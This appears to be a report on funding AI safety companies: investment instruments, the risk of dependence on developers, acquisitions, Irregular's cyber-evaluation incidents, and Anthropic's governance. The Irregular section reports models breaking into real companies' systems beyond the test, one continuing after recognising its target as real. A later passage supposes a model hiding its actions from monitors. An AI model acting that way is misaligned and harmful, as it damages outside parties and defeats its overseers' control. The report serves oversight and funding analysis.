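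Goodfire is the better choice for reducing severe risk, but $10 million would add little to either company. A smaller sum could make more difference at TamperSec. In 2025, Catalyze Impact reported that TamperSec wanted up to $1.5 million for engineering and $500,000 for a project on sharing security test results. TamperSec said nobody else was making progress in its field. Some of the demand for its product depends on international agreements that don't yet exist. That would put off many investors, so money from a funder who can wait would be more likely to matter, but it may also mean that the product never finds enough buyers. TamperSec hoped to be selling by the end of 2025, so a funder should ask who has bought its product.

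### Grant, equity or convertible note

A grant is best for work that no customer will pay for. Hobbhahn puts nearly all theoretical research and most AI governance work in this group. He also mentions research that could support a small consultancy but would never grow fast enough for investors. The funder gets no shares or return, but can pay in stages and attach conditions to each payment.

Luthien, which makes controls for coding agents, began as a nonprofit and is becoming a public benefit corporation, partly because grant decisions take too long in a fast-moving market. It had also joined a startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. A foundation that has paid for a nonprofit's research should ask what will happen to that research if the nonprofit converts. When Apollo made the same change, it had an outside firm value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company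 bought it at that price.

Equity usually fits best once the company has a product and both sides can agree on what the company is worth. The funder buys new shares at a fixed price and can negotiate for a board seat, regular financial reports and the right to invest in later rounds. The legal work takes time and money, so equity makes little sense for very small investments.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when the company next sells equity. It lets the funder and the company put off agreeing on what the company is worth. Suppose a funder lends $1 million at 6 percent interest, with the right to convert at a 20 percent discount. A year later the company sells shares at $1 each. The funder is owed $1.06 million and converts it at 80 cents a share, receiving 1.325 million shares. If the company hasn't sold any shares when the loan is due, it owes the funder cash. A struggling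 startup probably won't have the cash, so the funder must either extend the loan or demand repayment and risk forcing the company to close.

Funders can also combine these instruments. Apollo still takes philanthropic money for some of its research while investors pay for the product. Hobbhahn proposes funding researchers for six months while they find out whether their work could become a business. The money would turn into equity if it could and count as a donation if not. The funder with $10 million could sensibly put $1 million into a note now and make an equity investment once a named team at a frontier developer is using the product.

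### What a 1 percent stake can do

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund uses a variant of the convertible note called a SAFE, short for simple agreement for future equity. A SAFE also turns into shares at a later funding round, but it isn't a loan, so it carries no interest and never falls due. The fund's $10 million cap is the highest valuation at which its $100,000 can convert:

$100,000 / $10,000,000 = 1 percent

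This assumes the $10 million includes the fund's own money. If it doesn't, the stake is about 0.99 percent. If new investors value the company at $20 million, the fund still converts at $10 million and pays half their price per share. If they value it at $5 million, the fund converts at that figure and gets 2 percent.

The stake then shrinks as the company issues shares to new investors (dilution). If new investors get 20 percent of the company in each funding round, earlier shareholders keep 80 percent of what they had. After three rounds, the fund has 1 percent × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51 percent. The table compares the fund with an investor who starts with 25 percent, using invented company values.

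| Stage | Company's value | Fund's stake | Value of fund's stake | Stake of larger investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | 1.00% | $100,000 | 25.0% |
| After one round | $25 million | 0.80% | $200,000 | 20.0% |
| After two rounds | $100 million | 0.64% | $640,000 | 16.0% |
| After three rounds | $400 million | 0.51% | $2.05 million | 12.8% |

The fund has made about 20 times its money, but its share of the company has halved. It could never have won a vote with 1 percent anyway, and a SAFE normally carries no vote until it converts.

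This leaves the fund to influence companies through selection and advice. It has most influence when it decides whom to back, because a first $100,000 may persuade founders to leave their jobs and start. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund looks for companies working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability, security, compliance and misinformation. The list is broad enough that a tool for routine compliance could qualify as easily as one that prevents a disaster. After investing, Ralston offers weekly meetings and coaching for applications to Y Combinator, the startup program he used to run. Founders may well take his advice, but they can ignore it if a big customer wants something else.

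An investor with 25 percent has more options. One is the right to buy a proportional share of each new round, which prevents dilution but can be expensive. If the company raises $20 million, the investor must invest another $5 million to stay at 25 percent. Another option is to ask for rules that protect the company's mission whoever owns it. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, is the first such director. The other two directors can still outvote him unless the company's rules give him a veto.

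### Specialist funds and the size of the sector

A funder who doesn't want to pick safety companies can back a fund that specializes in them. Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, invests only in what it calls AI assurance, technology that keeps AI secure, aligned and beneficial. DNV committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund after working with the firm for six months. DNV is itself an assurance company, so it stands to gain new tools and contacts as well as any financial return.

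Juniper defines assurance widely. *Juniper Ventures*, a page from the AI safety research training program MATS, lists energy and physical networking among the firm's interests, alongside audits, evaluations and interpretability. More energy and better networks would help developers train larger models. The second fund's first three investments also have mixed results on the four tests. Apollo works on severe failures but had more investors than it needed. Alien Labs verifies the identity of people and AI agents, which could help against fraud and perhaps against agents that hide what they are. Workshop Labs builds private AI systems for people who handle sensitive data, so its link to severe harm is less clear.

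Other funds describe their aims in even broader terms. Lionheart Ventures backs the wise development of transformative technologies, and Mythos Ventures invests early in technologies it considers good for society as AI advances. Halcyon Futures, a combined nonprofit and venture fund, wants AI to be safe and secure, and can make both grants and investments. Metaplanet, founded by Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to a test of additionality, since it favors projects that reduce existential risks and tends to skip well-known problems that already have plenty of funding.

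A backer can't learn much from these descriptions about what a fund will buy. The backer can learn more by asking for the full list of past investments, putting each through the four tests, and finding out which companies the managers turned down and why. A backer should also ask whether the managers may accept a lower return for the sake of safety.

There is no reliable figure for the size of the sector, but a few funding rounds give some sense of scale. Alice, which tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, raised $140 million in August 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *Schwartz*, although its valuation is disputed. Gray Swan raised $40 million and White Circle $11 million in May. With Goodfire and WitnessAI included, the five companies raised $399 million. The total is $330 million without WitnessAI and White Circle, which mainly sell guardrails to businesses, and Goodfire and Alice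 account for $290 million of that.

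## How a safety company can stop adding to safety

A safety company that passes the four tests when a funder invests can fail them a few years later. It may come to depend on the developers it assesses, or find that ordinary business security pays better. Its owners may sell it. Its work can also do harm. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests run by a company called Irregular.

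### Depending on developers

Suppose a testing company earns $20 million a year, including $6 million from one frontier developer, and spends $19 million. If it loses that client, its $1 million profit becomes a $5 million loss. The company's managers know that a harsh report could lose them the client, so they may soften the wording or avoid the most awkward questions, even if nobody at the developer threatens them.

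A client can also limit what an assessor finds by deciding what the assessor examines. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tested whether criminals could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI's stated reason, that the retraining took a lot of resources, was plausible, but the assessors were still judging tests that their client had designed and run.

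Developers also fund safety work directly, for example through the AI Safety Fund. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. The forum's founding members are the four companies that helped set up the fund. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent research bottlenecks. Applicants can guess which projects might embarrass a founding member and propose something else, so the forum's control can matter even if it never rejects a critical proposal.

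The Anthology Fund, which the venture firm Menlo Ventures launched with Anthropic in 2024, invests in many kinds of AI startups, including makers of safety tools. Menlo provides the fund's $100 million, and Anthropic offers the startups credits for using its models. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic, so a safety company that joins the fund gets a shareholder who gains when Anthropic grows. The company may also build its product around Anthropic's models. It would be in an awkward position if it then found those models unsafe.

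The main defense of these arrangements is that developers are the only buyers with frontier models to test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an auditing institute led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. An assessor that refused to deal with developers could study only what they had already released.

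This is a good reason to work with developers, but someone else can pay for the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models at public expense, sometimes with their safeguards switched off. The reason is also weaker for companies that sell monitoring or guardrails, since they have thousands of other possible customers.

An investor should ask each year how much of the company's revenue comes from its largest client, and whether the company has ever published a finding that a client disliked. Contract terms can protect an assessor's independence, and a company with a cash reserve can more easily insist on them. In the example above, a $5 million reserve would let the company operate for a year after losing its largest client.

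### Drifting towards business security

A safety company can depend less on developers by finding other customers, but those customers usually want a different product. If nine frontier developers each pay $2 million a year for safety tests, the company earns $18 million. If 2,000 ordinary businesses each pay $50,000 a year for a tool that stops staff from leaking data, it earns $100 million. Through a series of decisions that each look sensible, the company will probably put its best engineers on the second product.

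Apollo Research, which became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, is a useful company to watch for whether a safety company keeps adding to safety. It said that demand for its research and model evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also thought that safety tools were far behind what the risks required, and that a company could more easily grow to the size needed. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

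Apollo plans to sell first to companies at the forefront of making or using AI agents, and then to adapt its tools for a broader market. Drift is most likely to begin at that second step. So far, Apollo has kept working on frontier risks. In a September 2026 post, Apollo argued that outside assessors need access throughout a model's development, because tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the one that led OpenAI's agents to breach Hugging Face. But a few people can write such a post, so it is weak evidence of how most of the staff spend their time.

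Staff numbers are better evidence. Suppose a company has 20 employees, 10 of whom work on severe risks. Five years later it has 100 employees, and only the same 10 work on severe risks. The company hasn't cut that work, but the share of staff doing it has fallen from half to a tenth, and an investor who funded the growth has mostly funded ordinary security work. This change often shows up in job advertisements before it shows up in the accounts.

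Apollo has tried to protect its research by putting product development in a separate team, and its mission director can object if the company shifts too far toward products. An investor could ask for a firmer commitment, such as spending a fixed share of revenue on frontier safety. Some shift toward products may be worth accepting if the profits from business customers pay for research that no donor would fund.

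### Selling to a larger company

A company that buys a safety company can build the safety technology into its own products. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. Robust Intelligence tested AI models and filtered their inputs and outputs, and Cisco used its technology in AI Defense, a security product for businesses. In 2025, the security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, a Swiss maker of guardrails, and planned to make it the basis of its own AI security work. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose open-source tool tests AI applications for weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the tool into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to keep the open-source version going.

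Cisco and Check Point have far more customers than Robust Intelligence and Lakera, the startups they bought, so the startups' products have probably reached more people. But those customers are mostly businesses with ordinary security problems. A funder who had backed either startup to reduce extreme risks would now have no stake in it and no say in what the new owner built.

Promptfoo raises a different problem because its new owner, OpenAI, is a frontier developer. Businesses use the tool to test applications built on models from many developers, and some may not trust a comparison made with a tool that one of those developers owns. Anyone can inspect the open-source code, which helps, but OpenAI decides which features its staff work on.

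The same problem would be worse for a company that examines unreleased models. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire, one of its embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire would then have been part of OpenAI instead of an outside assessor. Its researchers might have gained computing power and closer access to OpenAI's models, but rival developers would have been reluctant to show their own models to a competitor.

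Investors have a conflict of interest here. In the earlier example of dilution, the larger investor ended up with 12.8 percent of a company worth $400 million, and would receive $51.2 million if the company were sold at that price. A venture fund usually has to return money to its backers within about ten years, so its managers may have planned on a sale from the start. Many investment agreements also have a drag-along clause, which lets a specified majority of shareholders force the others to sell.

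A sale may be coming when a large customer asks to invest, wants exclusive use of the product, or seeks the right to match any other buyer's offer. Investors are best placed to negotiate protection before they invest. An investor with a quarter of the company might get a veto over a sale to a frontier developer, or a rule that any buyer must keep serving other developers, but one with 1 percent almost certainly won't. Releasing the main tool under an open-source license gives some protection whatever the investor's stake, because others can keep using and improving the existing version. If the sale goes ahead, a philanthropist can put the proceeds into new safety companies. The $51.2 million would pay for five investments of $10 million.

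### Irregular's tests reach real companies

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. It raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Sequoia wrote at the time that working inside frontier developers gave Irregular "unprecedented access." Irregular would have appealed to an investor because it worked on a severe risk and its clients were the leading developers.

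Irregular tested models with a hacking exercise against a fictional company on a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but some of the machines were connected to it by mistake. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. When models looked beyond the simulation for their target, they found real companies and treated them as part of the exercise.

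Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three incidents happened in Irregular's test environment, the earliest in April. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo says not every case found at Anthropic involved his company. Models from three other developers also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Date made public in 2026 | What its models did | How the developer explained it |
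|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Broke into the systems of three organizations | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and weak checks on both sides |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Broke into a real website and used credentials to operate it | An error in the set-up of the test environment |
| Meta | August 5 | Broke into another company's online service | An error by Irregular |
| Google | September 18 | Entered the systems of three companies, then stopped | Gemini mistook the companies for authorized targets |

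Anthropic's models did the most serious damage that any of the four developers has described. In four test runs, one model took credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model a way into a security company. The first model carried on after identifying its target as real in its written reasoning. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Google said its own incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

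Neither Irregular nor its clients noticed the problem for about three months. Anthropic discovered it in July while searching old test records, after OpenAI had disclosed the separate breach of Hugging Face. Of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, six were involved in its three incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Spot checks could easily have missed the problem, so Irregular and its clients needed software that monitored every run.

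The AI Security Institute was quicker to detect an incident of its own that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access, and some acted against real people and services outside the test. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was involved in two of the 19 events. Public evaluators can cause harm as well, but good monitoring gives it less time to spread.

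### Who took the blame and what changed

Meta blamed Irregular for the error. Anthropic was more generous, listing checks that either company could have made and promising to approach the fixes as though it were solely responsible. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has accepted that his company made a configuration error, which he put down to human error and time pressure. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Nevo adds that Anthropic's instructions to a model contributed to one incident and that Irregular couldn't see them. These accounts are fairly consistent. Irregular ran the machines, Anthropic told its models what to expect, and nobody made sure that the machines matched what the models had been told.

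In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) points out that the incidents were substantially one problem at one supplier, although they looked at first like four developers losing control of four models. That makes them less alarming as evidence about the models, but more worrying for anyone who funds testing companies. Because the field has so few specialists, one company's mistake affected four of the largest AI developers.

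Irregular's handling of the news also shows why dependence on clients matters. It told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July. On August 7, it declined to tell a reporter whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its incidents six weeks later. It said it had not needed to disclose them because Gemini had stopped by itself (Qazinform, *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*). Irregular may have had a duty of confidentiality to Google, but it kept quiet about a client even though it is paid to warn about dangerous models.

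The findings Irregular published in August gave no dates or total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that outsiders couldn't verify anything in the findings. Irregular argued that the disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were not materially separate incidents. That reasonably describes the cause, but each company whose systems a model entered still suffered its own breach.

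Irregular says it has fixed the fault and added safeguards. It plans to document its tests better, monitor its logs more closely and share information about incidents faster, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It has also promised a paper on how to run such tests safely. Lahav says the repair was simple and took less than a day, so the hard part was noticing the fault.

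The other organizations changed their practices too. Anthropic promised to monitor more of its test records and check its suppliers more rigorously, and it was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organization METR. OpenAI began reviewing its rules for outside testing. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

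On October 16, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organizations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up, and to begin a test only when leaders are satisfied with the risk.

Irregular's business doesn't seem to have suffered. Nevo says it has lost no clients and has stronger relationships with them than before. He has an interest in saying so, but developers do have few alternatives. An investor therefore can't count on customers to punish a careless testing company and has to watch for trouble directly.

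Rapid growth and rushed tests are warning signs. Irregular had about 50 employees and sometimes ran hundreds of copies of a single model at once. A funder without security expertise can still ask who reads the logs and when someone last checked that an isolated machine really was isolated. The funder can also make part of its investment depend on an outside firm testing the company's controls. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that clients should be able to find out, months later, whether a faulty set-up affected their tests, which would require a record of exactly how the company configured each test.

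### When safety work makes AI more powerful

Even a test that goes as planned can do harm if the developer uses it to build a more capable model. In a hacking exercise, the model usually has to find a hidden piece of information, so software can check whether it succeeded. Developers train models by rewarding success on tasks like this, so they could use the same exercise to make a model better at hacking.

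Irregular tests models and, according to Nevo, also helps train them to be safer and better at defending computer systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, called the company a "training partner" in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Attack and defense are hard to separate here, since a model that finds a weakness to repair has also found one that a criminal could use. But neither remark shows that Irregular has made any model better at attacking.

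Lahav argues in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI is currently improving attacks faster than defenses, and calls for a deliberate effort to speed up defensive work. That is a good reason to give defenders new tools before attackers get them, but a weaker reason to train the underlying model in skills that help both sides, unless the developer can control who uses those skills.

Safety work can also help a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic describes cyber evaluations as a critical step in developing and releasing its models, partly because the results help it design safeguards. An earlier release may do no harm if the safeguards work, but if they are weak, a reputable outside test could make the developer and its customers too confident.

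Making a safety product more useful to developers tends to raise both the chance that the right people use it (U) and the harm from faster capabilities (C). Leaving additionality aside, the product's value in the earlier formula is P × U − C, so greater usefulness can raise or lower it. The usual reply to worries about capability spillover is that safety tools have to be useful to developers because a tool that nobody uses prevents nothing, but this accounts only for the effect on U.

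Suppose P is 100, U is 0.2 and C is 5, so the product is worth 15. The company then redesigns it to suit developers better, which raises U to 0.6. If C rises to 30, the product is worth 30, and the redesign was a good idea. If C rises to 50, the product is worth only 10, even though three times as many of the right people are likely to use it. These numbers are also invented, but a funder can ask how each new feature changes both P × U and C.

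A company's sales material can show whether it is selling developers something other than safety. Warning signs include promises of faster launches or higher scores, and offers of its test exercises as training material. Keeping tests secret is often the best protection against developers training on them. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, holds back some of the questions for its AILuminate test so that it can rotate them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions.

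If an assessor keeps its tests secret, a developer that learns only its score will find it harder to fix the problem. The assessor can partly avoid this by describing the kind of failure it found without handing over the test itself. The funder can ask for a written policy that states whether clients may train their models on test material and requires board approval for any exception.

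## Anthropic: a safety company that became a frontier developer

Early investors in Anthropic paid for safety research and a new frontier developer together, whereas the funder with $10 million has separate offers from a safety company and a developer. Anthropic's seven founders had left OpenAI to do safety research, and they planned to do it on frontier models that they trained themselves.

### The founding argument

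The argument for starting Anthropic begins with the premise that other companies would build very powerful AI anyway, so careful researchers could not prevent it by staying out. This was a reasonable forecast when the founders left OpenAI, around the start of 2021. But even if the other companies would have built it anyway, they might have taken years longer with one fewer rival.

The second premise is that much safety research needs frontier models, because some dangerous behavior appears only in very capable ones. For example, researchers can't study how a model acts when it detects a test if the model is too weak to detect one. Anthropic still holds this view. It describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" in its listing prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The premise is true of some research, but outsiders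 such as Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute have studied frontier models without training their own. They depend on developers for access.

Frontier models are also so expensive that anyone who wants to train them needs a large business to pay for them. This third premise turned a research group into a developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. No safety research program needs that much, and most of the computing power will train and run products.

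Finally, the founders argued that a careful company at the frontier could raise industry standards. Rivals might copy its practices to attract staff and customers, and governments might write those practices into law. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and other developers later published their own. But developers can also copy each other in weakening their commitments, and the four leading American developers have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

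Critics object that Anthropic added a competitor and sped up the race. Suppose a developer will delay a risky model only if all its rivals wait too, and its one rival has a 70 percent chance of waiting. A more careful company then enters the market, with a 90 percent chance of waiting. The chance that both rivals wait is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, so even a careful newcomer makes a delay less likely. If the newcomer's example also raises the first rival's chance of waiting to 80 percent, the chance that both wait is 72 percent, slightly higher than the original 70 percent. The newcomer makes a delay more likely only if it raises the first rival's chance above about 78 percent.

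These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement over whether Anthropic has changed its rivals enough to justify the extra competition. Anthropic has only a modest lead over OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index*, but that doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI might have scored lower without Anthropic's example.

The prospectus gives the critics some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this will find it very hard to slow down while its rivals continue.

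### Who controls Anthropic

The founders knew that a written mission might not withstand commercial pressure. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits that company to developing powerful AI safely. At Anthropic, the founders divided control between themselves and an independent trust, and they kept this division when the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

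Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* uses the prospectus to describe Anthropic's five classes of common stock. Classes F, T and E give their holders votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9 percent of the total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters |
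| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Choosing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder, including the chief executive, has one vote on how to use it, and any four of them can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders have no majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A voters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a general question only when the founders are divided.

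The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, which give each another 1.6 percent of the total vote. If all seven vote the same way, they have 50.1 + 7 × 1.6, or about 61 percent.

This arrangement can end if enough founders leave Founder LLC, which they do by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for serious cause. If fewer than three founders or approved successors remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Until then, very few people could hold control, since two would be a majority if only three members were left.

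The trust has no vote on general matters, but it chooses four of the seven directors. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that their power over the board is meant to keep the company's governance in line with its mission. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has a background in global health, chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and these backgrounds support his view. But trustees who own no shares gain nothing from an early release, unlike nearly everyone else with power at Anthropic.

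The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three directors. The founders have 50.1 percent of that vote, so they decide the result if they agree. Two of these seats belong to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board. Anthropic had not yet named the third director when it filed an early version of the prospectus.

The other directors include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

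### How insiders can overrule the trust

The trust's power has always been limited because a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, as its designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. The designers called the trust a modest experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong.

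Critics saw this as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an online forum, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

Since the listing, insiders seem to hold most of the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it together. This fits what Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported earlier, that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some questions.

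Moving this power to insiders makes it harder for Amazon or Google, both large investors in Anthropic, to remove the trust for commercial reasons. It also lets the people the trust is supposed to check help remove it. A funder who counts the trust as a safeguard should first read the rules for changing it, including how large a vote the founders and employees need.

### A disputed release, step by step

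Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. In 3 of 500 tests, the model hid its actions from the software that monitored it. The safety team wants three months to find out why. The chief executive expects a rival to launch first and thinks the delay would cost $4 billion in sales, so he decides to release the model on time.

The safety team could take its case to the safety and risk committee. Narasimhan and Liddell could question managers, ask to see the test records and bring the dispute to the full board. The committee would first have to hear about the problem, since neither runs the company day to day.

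The board could then overrule the chief executive. If the four directors chosen by the trust all vote for a delay, they win four to three without any founder's support. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they may weigh its public purpose against the $4 billion. But if one of them votes with management, the model comes out on time.

The trustees could respond by replacing that director. They can't order a delay or dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a new board majority could do both. Finding and briefing a new director could take weeks, and by then the model might already be in use. The trustees' power is therefore better suited to changing how the company handles future releases than to stopping a particular one.

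If the trustees acted in time, the founders might ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Many employees own shares, so a delay that cost $4 billion would also cost them money. Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Microsoft, venture investors and employees with valuable shares pressed for his return, and he was back in five days. Two of the three remaining directors who had dismissed him then resigned. Time reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that this could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors have clearer legal duties to shareholders, but its employees could still threaten to leave, whatever the share structure.

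Public shareholders could do very little. If they all supported a delay and the founders all opposed it, they would lose the vote by about 61 percent to 39. The vote would probably come too late anyway.

If the chief executive wants the delay and shareholders want the release, the founders can ignore the shareholders, and the trustees have no financial reason to object. The structure therefore protects cautious founders from impatient investors much better than it restrains impatient founders. An investor who buys shares for the sake of safety is mostly relying on the judgment of the seven founders.

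### What Anthropic has done when safety was expensive

Anthropic's legal purpose doesn't settle how the company should act in such a dispute. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement, according to incorporation documents that Willison (2026) examined. The later wording refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version includes a standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its success. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

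Anthropic has already faced a few such tests. It limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, which meant giving up sales, at least for a time. But releasing a model that could attack other people's computers would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and government action, so an ordinary company might have limited access too.

Anthropic also decided not to build image and video generators, which it describes as commercially attractive, to save computing power for research and safety. This is weaker evidence, because computing power is scarce and a company that earns most of its money from businesses might have skipped those products anyway.

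Anthropic's safety research is easier to credit. One founder, Chris Olah, leads its work on interpretability, and outside researchers can use and criticize what it publishes. Anthropic has also committed to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, and these evaluators could expose problems that its managers would prefer not to disclose.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the pledge to pause training. The 2023 policy divided models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the pledge to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. A longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound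 the company in this way.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals continued. A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone, the most powerful models would soon belong to companies that may be less careful, and Anthropic would have fewer resources for safety research. But the same argument was available when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023. Keeping the commitment cost little then, because the company was worth about $4 billion and was nowhere near the point at which it might have to pause, but could have cost a great deal by the time Anthropic dropped it.

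Some investors may have bought shares in 2024 partly because of the pledge, but they had no way to enforce it in 2026. The directors could change the policy without ordinary shareholders' approval. A contract with the company, or a rule in its charter that outsiders could enforce, would have been harder to withdraw.

Anthropic still calls for the whole industry to slow down together. Mowshowitz points out that it won't slow down alone, and that the only step it will take by itself is admitting the evaluators. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he found a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. When a company says that only common rules can slow the race, the rules it proposes are a good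 test of its sincerity.

Readers of the prospectus disagree about how frankly Anthropic describes the danger. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls it remarkable that a company would warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to society." Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions such risks only briefly and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The warning is unusual for a prospectus but mild for a company whose founders have talked about extinction for years. Lawyers also have a reason to list every risk, since a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue.

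At the listing, Anthropic said it would not bend to business pressure. Opponents published an open letter and held protests. Both the promise and the protests are poor evidence of what managers will do. The prospectus is a little more useful, because in it Anthropic warns shareholders that its governance could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. That warning will make it harder for shareholders to claim they were not informed if they later complain about an expensive delay.

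### What early investors gained

Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in September 2023 to $61.5 billion in March 2025, the valuation at which it bought back shares from employees, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Its value reached $965 billion in May 2026. Because of dilution, the value of an investor's stake grew more slowly than the company's.

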